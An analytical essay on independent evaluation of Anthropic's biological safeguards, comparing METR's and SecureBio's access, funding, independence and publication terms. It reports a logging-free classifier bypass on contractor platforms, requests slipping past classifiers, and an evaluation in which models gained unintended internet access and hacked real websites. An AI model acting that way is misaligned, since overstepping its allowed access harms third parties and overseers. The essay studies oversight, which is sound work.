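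METR has the deepest known access to Anthropic of any organisation, but that access can't replace SecureBio's either. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report, and wrote that it lacked the relevant expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its proposals for studying AI companies cover alignment, control of AI agents and the acceleration of AI research. It may have hired biologists since the spring, but it hasn't announced that the embedded team will look at biology.

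Some checks on biological safeguards don't require a virologist. Someone with the right internal tools could confirm that the classifiers are running on every platform, or count how many applicants Anthropic turns away from its programme for vetted biologists. METR's team may well be able to do these checks. METR would find it harder to share biological evidence with SecureBio, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement in the spring and presumably still does.

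Anthropic hasn't explained why METR has wider access. The reason may be METR's longer record with the company, or that biological evidence is dangerous to share and each additional person who holds it makes a leak more likely. Evaluators do get attacked, and in August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. One involved a stolen key for public models, and the other a systematic probe of its public infrastructure. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information. The risk of such attacks would be a reason to have SecureBio's staff work on Anthropic's own computers, so that the evidence never has to leave the company. It therefore isn't a clear argument against embedding them.

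Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from multiple organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. SecureBio would be an obvious candidate for biology. 春夏冬 reports only that Anthropic will consider wider access after the current review.

The table separates SecureBio's two reviews because the details of the pilot may not apply to the current one.

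| | METR | SecureBio's pilot review | SecureBio's current review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Misalignment, monitoring of AI agents, automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, February Risk Report | Chemical and biological weapons, August Risk Report (reported) |
| People | Six in the embedded team | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Premises and equipment | Office space and company hardware | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
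| Documents and data | Private versions of Risk Reports; internal data on models, compute and staffing | Unredacted report and 110 more pages | Not disclosed |
| Models | Most capable internal models for the Frontier Risk Report; Claude Opus 5.5 before release; no unreleased models for the November assessment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Contact with staff | Staff encouraged to talk to the embedded team; roughly 15 interviews for the November assessment | Answers to more than 70 questions; direct contact not disclosed | Not disclosed |
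| Duration | Embedded access since October 2026; 11 weeks for the November assessment | Two months of questions and answers; total not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Type of output | Reviews of written arguments, tests of models and monitoring, its own risk assessments | Review of a written argument | Review of a written argument (reported) |
| Published results | Five reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments since October 2025; the November assessment; tests of Claude models and of Anthropic's monitoring | One review, July 2026 | None known by early December 2026 |

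## Funding, independence and the right to publish

An evaluator with good access is of little use to the public if the company under review pays it or edits its report. Anthropic, SecureBio and METR all want outside evaluators to be independent, but they set different conditions for independence.

An evaluator's independence depends on several things. An evaluator that owns shares in a company gains when the company looks safe. One that needs the company's money to pay its staff, or its equipment and goodwill to do the work, could lose that support by giving a harsh verdict. Independence also depends on who chooses the methods and who decides what the published report says. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, an unpaid volunteer has no financial conflict, but readers couldn't trust the volunteer's report if the company had rewritten it.

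### Anthropic's criteria and AEF-1

In the October post, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic handles publication rights separately, through the three tiers that 春夏冬 described.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, deals more with how an evaluator carries out a particular job. SecureBio explained how it applies the standard in its principles for model assessment, published in July 2026. SecureBio promises to ask for enough access, minimize conflicts of interest, choose its own methods, control the analysis and writing of its public reports, describe its methods openly and protect sensitive information.

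Anthropic's standard and AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it, differ most clearly on money. Anthropic allows payment but rules out financial dependence, which varies with the evaluator's size. A fee that is minor for a large consultancy might pay half the staff of a small nonprofit. AEF-1 also allows payment but requires the evaluator to disclose it. An evaluator that earned a large share of its income from one developer could therefore meet the disclosure rule and still fail Anthropic's test of dependence. An evaluator with no financial ties could pass that test while letting the company choose its methods, which SecureBio's rules forbid.

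Evaluators wrote AEF-1. SecureBio co-developed it, and METR's *Careers* page lists it among the standards METR has contributed to. Evaluators know where the pressure on their work comes from, so they are well placed to write it. But they also have a reason not to ban a kind of income that some of them rely on. SecureBio also checks its own compliance with the standard.

### Who pays SecureBio and METR

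SecureBio asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments and takes no money for others. Its published principles don't include how it decides which assessments to charge for. It discloses funding, or the lack of it, in all its public reports. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it doesn't let any AI developer control its research organisationally or financially.

These rules are reasonable, but charging only for costs doesn't remove the incentive to keep a client. Those costs presumably include salaries, and a small team that has hired people to do assessments needs more assessments to do.

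It isn't known whether Anthropic paid for the pilot review or is paying for the current one. If SecureBio publishes the current review, its own rule requires a funding statement, which would show whether Anthropic paid for it. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several frontier developers, and Anthropic uses some of those tests, so Anthropic may well be a paying customer even if the reviews are free. Neither organisation has confirmed this. SecureBio's contracts with American and European government bodies presumably make it less dependent on developers, but there are no public figures for how much of its income comes from each source.

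METR's rules are stricter, and it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with a small contract from the European AI Office, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free tokens from developers, in what METR calls significant amounts. It used them mostly for data analysis in the November assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the companies stopped supplying tokens, METR would have to pay for them or do less work. However, several companies provide them, and METR can't use them to pay salaries.

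Social ties are harder to regulate than payments. In September, Gyges argued that METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic, and quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Under accounting rules, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under similar rules.

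*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports a related complaint that some evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. This complaint is weaker as an argument about independence from Anthropic in particular, because a shared worry about AI could make an evaluator harsher as easily as kinder. Friendships and shared offices are more of a problem, since they make it awkward to publish a damning report about people the evaluator sees every week.

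SecureBio promises to disclose conflicts other than funding when they are relevant to an assessment, and has a separate conflict of interest policy. It isn't known whether any of its staff have personal ties to Anthropic's biology team, though some probably do because the field is small.

### SecureBio as test-maker and reviewer

SecureBio is also reviewing a company that uses its tests. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5.1 both include tests that SecureBio built or helped build, among them the Virology Capabilities Test and the long virology tasks. Anthropic uses the results as evidence on CB-1. If Anthropic also used them in the August Risk Report, SecureBio is judging an argument that relies partly on its own tests.

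Auditors generally aren't supposed to audit books that they helped to prepare, and the same concern applies to SecureBio's review even if everyone is honest. For example, a reviewer ought to ask whether Anthropic is right to retire the test on screening DNA orders and whether it relied on the test for too long. SecureBio helped to develop that test and may earn licence fees from it, so it would be judging its own product.

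SecureBio's tests also reflect a view about which abilities are dangerous. The virology test, for example, focuses on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. If that view is wrong, SecureBio could make the same mistake both when it builds a test and when it reviews an argument based on the scores. A reviewer from outside this small group might notice assumptions that SecureBio and Anthropic share.

However, few organisations know enough to do this work. A reviewer who had never built a biological benchmark could easily misread one. SecureBio knows where its tests are weak, and its private tasks could help it spot a score inflated by leaked questions, which would be much harder without them.

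The overlap also matters less than it first appears because the tests SecureBio helped build for Mythos 5.1 concern CB-1, whose protections Anthropic already applies, and not the harder judgement about CB-2. According to *SecureBio*, the reference page on the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also left out SecureBio's automated test of "creative biology" because expert red-teaming had superseded it.

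SecureBio has a real but manageable conflict of interest when it reviews evidence from tests it helped to build. It could name each of these tests in its review and disclose whether Anthropic pays to use it. Anthropic's policy also reportedly allows the company to split a review among several outsiders, so another body could judge the benchmark evidence while SecureBio handled the rest.

A more serious conflict of interest would arise if SecureBio had helped build the safeguards it is reviewing, because Anthropic's case on known weapons rests mainly on them. SecureBio has supplied developers with data for safeguards, but there is no public evidence that it helped build Anthropic's.

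### Accenture and the search for better funding

Accenture is the clearest case of a paid evaluator. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and says it does so because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. Each company plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year.

Anthropic and Accenture were already close business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group, with a dedicated practice built around Claude and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc pointed out that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

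Accenture could survive losing the evaluation contract, so it may not be financially dependent on Anthropic in the narrow sense. But it sells its clients services built on Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would hurt that business. Accenture would still have this incentive to report favorably if a government fund paid for the evaluation. SecureBio isn't known to sell anything built on Claude. On the available evidence, its possible conflict of interest is much smaller than Accenture's, although Accenture's terms of payment are far better documented.

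Pooled funding would at least stop a company from paying its own evaluator directly. Under a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, frontier AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first capital. According to the proposal, philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support independent assessment over the long term.

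METR's recent fundraising suggests that philanthropy can support at least one large evaluator. A smaller specialist like SecureBio has more to gain from a pooled fund, because it probably depends more on any one developer's business. But if the industry started and ran the fund, the companies as a group would still choose who gets paid, and an evaluator that embarrassed one of them might worry about how the others would react.

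### METR's right to publish

The fullest description of METR's October terms outside Anthropic's own site is in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), which quotes Anthropic at length. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege and information about the architecture of Anthropic's models.

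METR may also describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This discourages Anthropic from abusing its right to redact, because if it cut a passage merely for being embarrassing, METR could say publicly that the cut was unjustified.

METR criticised Anthropic in its published reviews of both the February and August Risk Reports. This is better evidence of independence than any list of principles. SecureBio has published an unfavourable finding about an OpenAI model, the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already fixed that problem, which made the report easier for the company to accept.

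#### The redactions of November 2026

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. The terms METR describes are broader than those in the October post. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The work began before Anthropic announced the new terms, which may explain the difference.

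METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

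Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is more than most redacted documents tell them, but they can't judge the missing evidence for themselves. That is a serious loss here because METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure about it. When experts are unsure what evidence means, it helps to have more people look at it. On Mowshowitz's reading, for example, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that conclusion.

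METR's earlier work shows that good access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the contrast. That report was about whether AI agents might escape supervision, while the November assessment was about how fast Anthropic can improve its models, which any competitor would want to know.

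In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. Brinsa complained that the public had received the conclusions without the evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. The November report partly has this problem, though METR is not to blame.

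It is unclear whether Anthropic could make the same cuts under the October terms. The examples listed include information about model architecture but not data on staffing or on how much AI speeds up research, and the list may not be complete. If the "narrow" categories turn out to cover anything that might help a competitor, the new terms will differ from the old ones mainly in letting METR complain.

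### Would such terms work in biology?

In November, Anthropic wanted to withhold evidence that METR had found useful, and METR told readers so. In biology, the evaluator often wants to withhold the evidence as well. SecureBio removes infohazards from its own reports, whether or not a developer asks. It identifies them by checking whether the material falls within the prompts that a model should refuse under BioTIER, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. When Marshall and colleagues found a dangerous theme that most models would discuss, they did not name it.

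This shared caution is right, but it removes a useful warning sign, because an evaluator that agrees with the company on every cut won't object when one goes too far. Some facts are also both dangerous to publish and embarrassing to the company. Suppose SecureBio found that a particular kind of request regularly got past Anthropic's classifiers. Publishing the method would help an attacker, and even revealing that the hole existed might encourage people to look for it. Anthropic would also be glad to keep the finding out of print. Readers would have no way to tell whether it was left out for safety or to spare Anthropic embarrassment.

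SecureBio's rules partly limit developers' influence over its reports. A developer may read a report before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but it has "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio decides what counts as an infohazard, with outside advice, and tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Using BioTIER's refusal set helps because SecureBio compiled it before any particular dispute, so a company can't add a topic just because a result on it looks bad.

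These are SecureBio's rules for assessing models. Its pilot review of the February Risk Report had different terms, as far as one can tell from 春夏冬's account.

| | Can the company block publication? | What can the company remove? | What can the evaluator say about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November assessment | No veto reported | Any non-public information | That there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
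| METR's October terms | No | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Also whether the redactions were justified |
| SecureBio's rules for model assessments | No provision for a veto | Confidential business information, but not to hide poor results | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |
| SecureBio's pilot for Anthropic | Yes | Not known in detail | Not known |
| SecureBio's current review | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

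Anthropic's veto over the pilot's publication is hard to reconcile with the principles that SecureBio published the same month. If a company can't hide one bad result under those principles, it shouldn't be able to hide the whole report. SecureBio may not consider the principles binding here, since they cover model assessments and the pilot was a review of a written argument. Or the veto may have been limited to dangerous information, in which case the conflict would be small. Anthropic didn't use the veto to suppress the whole review, but a reviewer who knows that the company can stop publication may write more gently, and readers wouldn't be able to tell.

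Most of METR's October terms could apply to biology. Anthropic could give up its veto without endangering anyone, because SecureBio would still remove infohazards itself. SecureBio could also say whether it considered Anthropic's redactions justified. Its descriptions of the redactions would have to be vaguer than METR's, because even naming the subject of a missing passage might show an attacker where to look. In most cases, SecureBio could safely publish a statement such as "One redacted section concerns a weakness in the safeguards, and it lowers our confidence in the conclusion", which would be very useful.

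A category called "infohazards" would be the hardest part of METR's terms to copy, since almost anything about biological weapons could fit under it. Anthropic and SecureBio would need to agree on who settles disputes about what it covers. A government body with the necessary clearances could do this, or could at least read what the public can't, much as Mowshowitz wants Congress to do with the November report. Anthropic and SecureBio could also agree to publish some passages later. A jailbreak is usually much less dangerous once the company has fixed it, though knowledge about how to make a weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

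A lot of useful evidence is safe to publish now. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff from SecureBio and METR, proposed a standard for how developers report the results of chemical and biological tests, including what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results influenced decisions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test and in which contexts the results apply. None of this requires publishing dangerous instructions. For example, SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra gave refusal rates, dates and model versions without including a dangerous sequence.

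A review of the August Risk Report could likewise list the claims SecureBio accepted, how many experts' notes it read and whether Anthropic had refused any requests. SecureBio's terms with Anthropic for that review are not public, so outsiders don't know whether SecureBio may publish even this much. Its principles don't include a promise to tell the public if a company blocks a report. If no review appears, outsiders may not know whether SecureBio is still working on it, chose to keep it private or was not allowed to publish it.

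## What an outside review can and cannot detect

Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. For an outside review to reduce biological risk, though, four things have to be true:

1. The reviewer sees the relevant evidence.
2. The reviewer can judge it.
3. The reviewer can report it while it still matters.
4. The company changes something as a result.

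A review that Anthropic ignored could still help a government or a customer decide how much to trust the company. But a flaw in a classifier remains until Anthropic fixes it, so the argument depends on the fourth premise as much as on the others.

### Seeing the evidence: the contractor platforms

For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models. The public learned of this in August 2026. Nobody has published an analysis of whether an outsider could have found the gap first, so the answer here is inferred from the known facts.

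Someone with only the public documents could not have identified the platforms, and the unredacted February report that SecureBio read in its pilot would probably not have been enough either. Questions might have helped, but SecureBio would have had to ask whose accounts carried the marker that let traffic skip the classifiers. The answer would have included tens of thousands of people who did not work for Anthropic. If SecureBio had instead asked which traffic skipped the classifiers, an engineer could have answered in good faith that only internal traffic did, because Anthropic had intended the marker for internal use.

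The gap closed in April, and SecureBio published its pilot review in July. If some of SecureBio's two months of questions came after April, Anthropic may already have known about the gap when it answered them. Neither organisation has said whether Anthropic told SecureBio about it.

An evaluator with access to the model would usually have missed the problem, because evaluators tend to get a version with the normal classifiers or one with the classifiers deliberately off, and neither shows what happens on a contractor's account. An evaluator who thought to test from a contractor's login could have found the problem in minutes by sending a few prompts that the classifiers block for the public. Those prompts would have reached the model, and the evaluator would have noticed this if they counted classifier blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

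An embedded evaluator had the best chance of detecting the problem. They could have listed every route by which outsiders reach a model and compared the traffic on each route with the classifiers' records. That comparison could have revealed that records were missing for 133 million exchanges over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day. Searching the records for dangerous conversations would have found nothing, because the marker had also turned off logging. The evaluator could also have talked to Anthropic's own red-teamers, who used the same infrastructure and might have noticed that nothing blocked them.

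Yet Anthropic's staff had this kind of access and missed the problem, so to catch failures like this, outside reviewers should aim for more than matching the staff's understanding. Mowshowitz points to another failure, an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

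According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the August Risk Report misrepresented or left out what the company knew. In 24 minutes, the model wrote a review that called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Anthropic, as the model acknowledged in its review. Still, if it could find this much in 24 minutes, a human reviewer with the same files should be able to find a lot. But a reviewer can only find facts that are somewhere in the files, and the contractor gap probably wasn't in them before April.

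### Judging the evidence: a sudden jump in capability

Mowshowitz accepted that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but expects some later model to bring a step change. He wrote in November 2026, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." He thinks Anthropic's assessments usually lead to good decisions, so his doubt is about the unusual case.

A jump could be hard to see coming because an average score can hide the change that matters most. Suppose a project has five necessary steps, and a group using a model has a 95% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 2% chance of completing the fifth. If the steps are independent, the group's chance of finishing is about 1.6%. Now suppose a new model raises the chance on the hard step to 50%. The average over the five steps rises from 76% to 86%, which looks like ordinary progress, but the chance of finishing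 rises to about 41%. These numbers are invented, and real projects are messier because people can retry a step or find a way around it.

Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is a real example from outside biology. According to Mowshowitz, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's overall capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's own past research, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. A reviewer who saw only the index would have thought the two models were close.

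A jump might also come without a new model. Mowshowitz expects that someone will find a way to overcome the current models' weaknesses, which could happen months after a release. In Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, the teams reported significant operational problems that came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from the model. Better software might therefore improve the same model's results, which could make a verdict that was right at release wrong later.

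#### What expertise a reviewer needs

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argued in October that reviewers need more than access. According to EconoTimes, she said they need expertise suited to the systems they assess, and that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about access. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in assessing frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong. Evaluators in biology also need to know which steps of a project are hard.

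SecureBio clearly has expertise in virology, but some of the judgements in Anthropic's August Risk Report are of a different kind. In the report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic estimates the risk from novel weapons in three steps:

- Each threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt.
- Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19.
- If it succeeds, the chance that the weapon is used, on purpose or by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade.

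Multiplying these gives a risk between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic puts 1 in 50 per decade at the high end of estimates of the total risk and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. Ten such actors would produce that range.

Any reviewer can check the multiplication, but the inputs are much harder to judge. Mowshowitz considers the chance of use far too low, especially for accidents, and questions whether the chance of success is independent of how much AI helps. A virologist can help estimate the chance of success, but a historian or an intelligence analyst would be better placed to estimate how often states start weapons programmes and how often dangerous material escapes. Whether SecureBio consulted such people for either review is not public.

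SecureBio expects the danger in biology to emerge along a spectrum rather than at a single clear line, partly because someone still has to do physical work in a laboratory. This fits with Mowshowitz's worry that test scores can rise gradually while the practical effect arrives suddenly, when a model removes the last obstacle for some group.

A reviewer could prepare for this by tracking the hardest steps separately and writing down in advance which result would change its verdict. Testing earlier would also help. In September, OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess its models during training as well as before launch, though it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Early tests could warn of a jump in capability that comes from training, but they can't reveal a trick that users discover later.

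### Reporting in time: safeguards that change after release

A correct review can become outdated when a company changes its safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) described as deliberately conservative. In the same document, Anthropic promised to reduce false alarms as quickly as possible. In early August, it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained the classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as "a rewrite, not a removal".

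The model that answers blocked requests also changed, from Claude Opus 4.8 at launch to Claude Opus 5 by August. This is easy to overlook because the classifier could block the same requests as before, yet users would get different help. The change matters in biology because Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application for research on the smallpox virus family in one of Anthropic's September cases.

Anthropic published its August Risk Report on 14 August, but the report covers only the period up to 15 July. The classifier rewrite happened between those dates. If SecureBio relies only on the report for its current review, it will be judging biology safeguards on Fable 5 that Anthropic had replaced before the report was published. That would not be SecureBio's fault. Anthropic could easily provide the newer data, but it isn't known whether it has.

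Even a test just before release can miss the final safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer went a little too far in concluding that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, because a test of an earlier configuration is still some evidence. But the last change before release could break a safeguard.

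Repeated testing is a better way to catch such changes. Through its regular BioTIER runs, SecureBio found within a week that Claude Opus 5.5's blocks had loosened. Because it asked the same questions each time, the kind of consistency Solaiman wants, it could tell that the model had changed and not the test.

Repeated tests also have limits. They cover only the versions of a model that the tester can reach, so even repeated runs on public models would not have revealed the missing classifiers on the contractor platforms. They can also miss a problem that lasts only a few days between runs. And if a developer works out what is in a fixed set of prompts, it can optimize for those prompts.

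Speed also depends on permission to publish. SecureBio can publish results on public models at any time, but Anthropic could reportedly veto publication of the pilot review. A reviewer that needs the company's permission to disclose a newly opened gap can't warn the public in time, though it can still warn the company.

### Getting the company to act

SecureBio doubts that outside evaluation reliably changes what companies do. In August 2026, it wrote that auditors' access varies between developers, that "companies often define the scope of testing themselves", and that nothing requires developers to act on the findings. SecureBio made these points about the industry without singling out Anthropic, a month after publishing its pilot review of the company.

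Companies sometimes act without being forced. OpenAI restored the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported them. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, its questions led to several revisions of the report and of METR's own review. The OpenAI case is stronger evidence for the fourth premise because OpenAI changed the model itself. Revising a report helps readers but doesn't by itself make a model safer.

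Anthropic put less effort into responding to its own model's criticisms. According to The Next Web, the company called them fair and said two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It published the report anyway. An outside reviewer could easily get the same response, particularly when its findings arrive just before a deadline.

SecureBio's pilot is not publicly known to have led to any changes at Anthropic. SecureBio may have prompted changes that Anthropic never announced, or it may have found nothing that needed changing.

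Reviewers who depend on voluntary access also have a reason to soften their criticism. "You have to stay on their good side," one interviewee said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). METR has shown that a reviewer can criticise Anthropic and keep its access. But Anthropic chose to allow that, and another company might not.

A government can force a change much faster. According to SecureBio, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable after the model's release. Anthropic shut the model down worldwide, and the department later lifted the restrictions. SecureBio regards this as improvisation, noting that officials had raised their concerns about the model's safeguards in informal talks rather than through an established process. It wants a proper system in place before a similar scare in biology.

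### What SecureBio and Anthropic want from governments

Both organisations have proposed rules for the US government. SecureBio's proposals concern biology, while the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June also covers cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

| | SecureBio, August 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must accept outside evaluation | Developers of any model the government buys or deploys | Developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending |
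| What the evaluator does | Tests biological capabilities | Examines models and safeguards, makes its own risk assessment, and publishes a review of the developer's risk report |
| How to ensure quality | Standard tests that give comparable results | Published standards, possible licensing and ratings of evaluators |
| Why a developer would act | Protection from liability if it submits to testing and addresses the risks | Possible fines, bans on new releases and, in extreme cases, limits on existing models |

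SecureBio also wants a national system that keeps advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. Currently, each company makes its own rules, and some release models openly. Evaluation alone can't solve this problem, because a careful developer's limits do little good if a user can get the same help from a less careful one.

#### The disagreement about liability

SecureBio argues that developers already risk lawsuits if their models contribute to harm, so legal protection would give them a reason to test early and fix what they find. Under Anthropic's framework, however, compliance with a federal regime should not by itself give a company a safe harbor from liability under state law.

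SecureBio's safe harbor is attractive because a company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to look for dangers, since a written finding could later be evidence that it knew about them. But legal protection would make a favorable evaluation very valuable, which would give companies more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. If Congress adopted SecureBio's safe harbor, it would need a similar system.

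Both organisations have a stake in whether testing and reporting are required. Required testing would bring work to SecureBio, which gives its own BioTIER as an example of the tests it has in mind. Anthropic already publishes system cards and risk reports, so rules requiring them would cost it less than they would cost a rival that doesn't.

#### How the proposals would handle the three cases

At about the time of the pilot, Anthropic was asking for a law that would give evaluators better terms than SecureBio is known to have had. An evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, answers to reasonable questions and access to the developer's most capable models. It could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct, as long as it protected confidential information. SecureBio isn't known to have had access to a model or the same freedom to publish.

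Even so, these terms would probably not have exposed the contractor gap. The June framework gives evaluators documents, models and answers, but no right to work inside the company. Its ban on misleading statements would punish a developer that lied to a reviewer, but Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap and so could not have lied about it. SecureBio's proposed capability tests would not have covered the contractor platforms.

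One option in Anthropic's framework would stop the government agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The agency could step in only if the developer or its evaluator had found a significant danger, or if the evaluation was missing or inadequate. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions. But if the developer and a competent evaluator both missed a sudden jump, an agency that had spotted it would have no power to act.

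An outside review would also miss some changes made to safeguards after a model's release. Anthropic would require a new system card when a company deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The August change to Fable 5 loosened safeguards on a model that was already on sale, so it isn't clear that the rule would apply. If it doesn't, the change might not appear in a published document until the next risk report, up to six months later. SecureBio's standard tests could detect the change sooner if someone ran them regularly, but SecureBio's proposal doesn't set a schedule.

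#### Laws already on the way

Even if Congress does not act, a law Illinois adopted in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. SecureBio says Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems and give a seal of approval to those that pass.

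A compliance audit is narrower than a risk review. If the Illinois audits check whether safeguards run everywhere a company says they do, they could catch another gap like the one on the contractor platforms. They would be much less useful for detecting a badly set threshold, because a company can follow its own CB-2 policy perfectly even if the policy sets the threshold in the wrong place.
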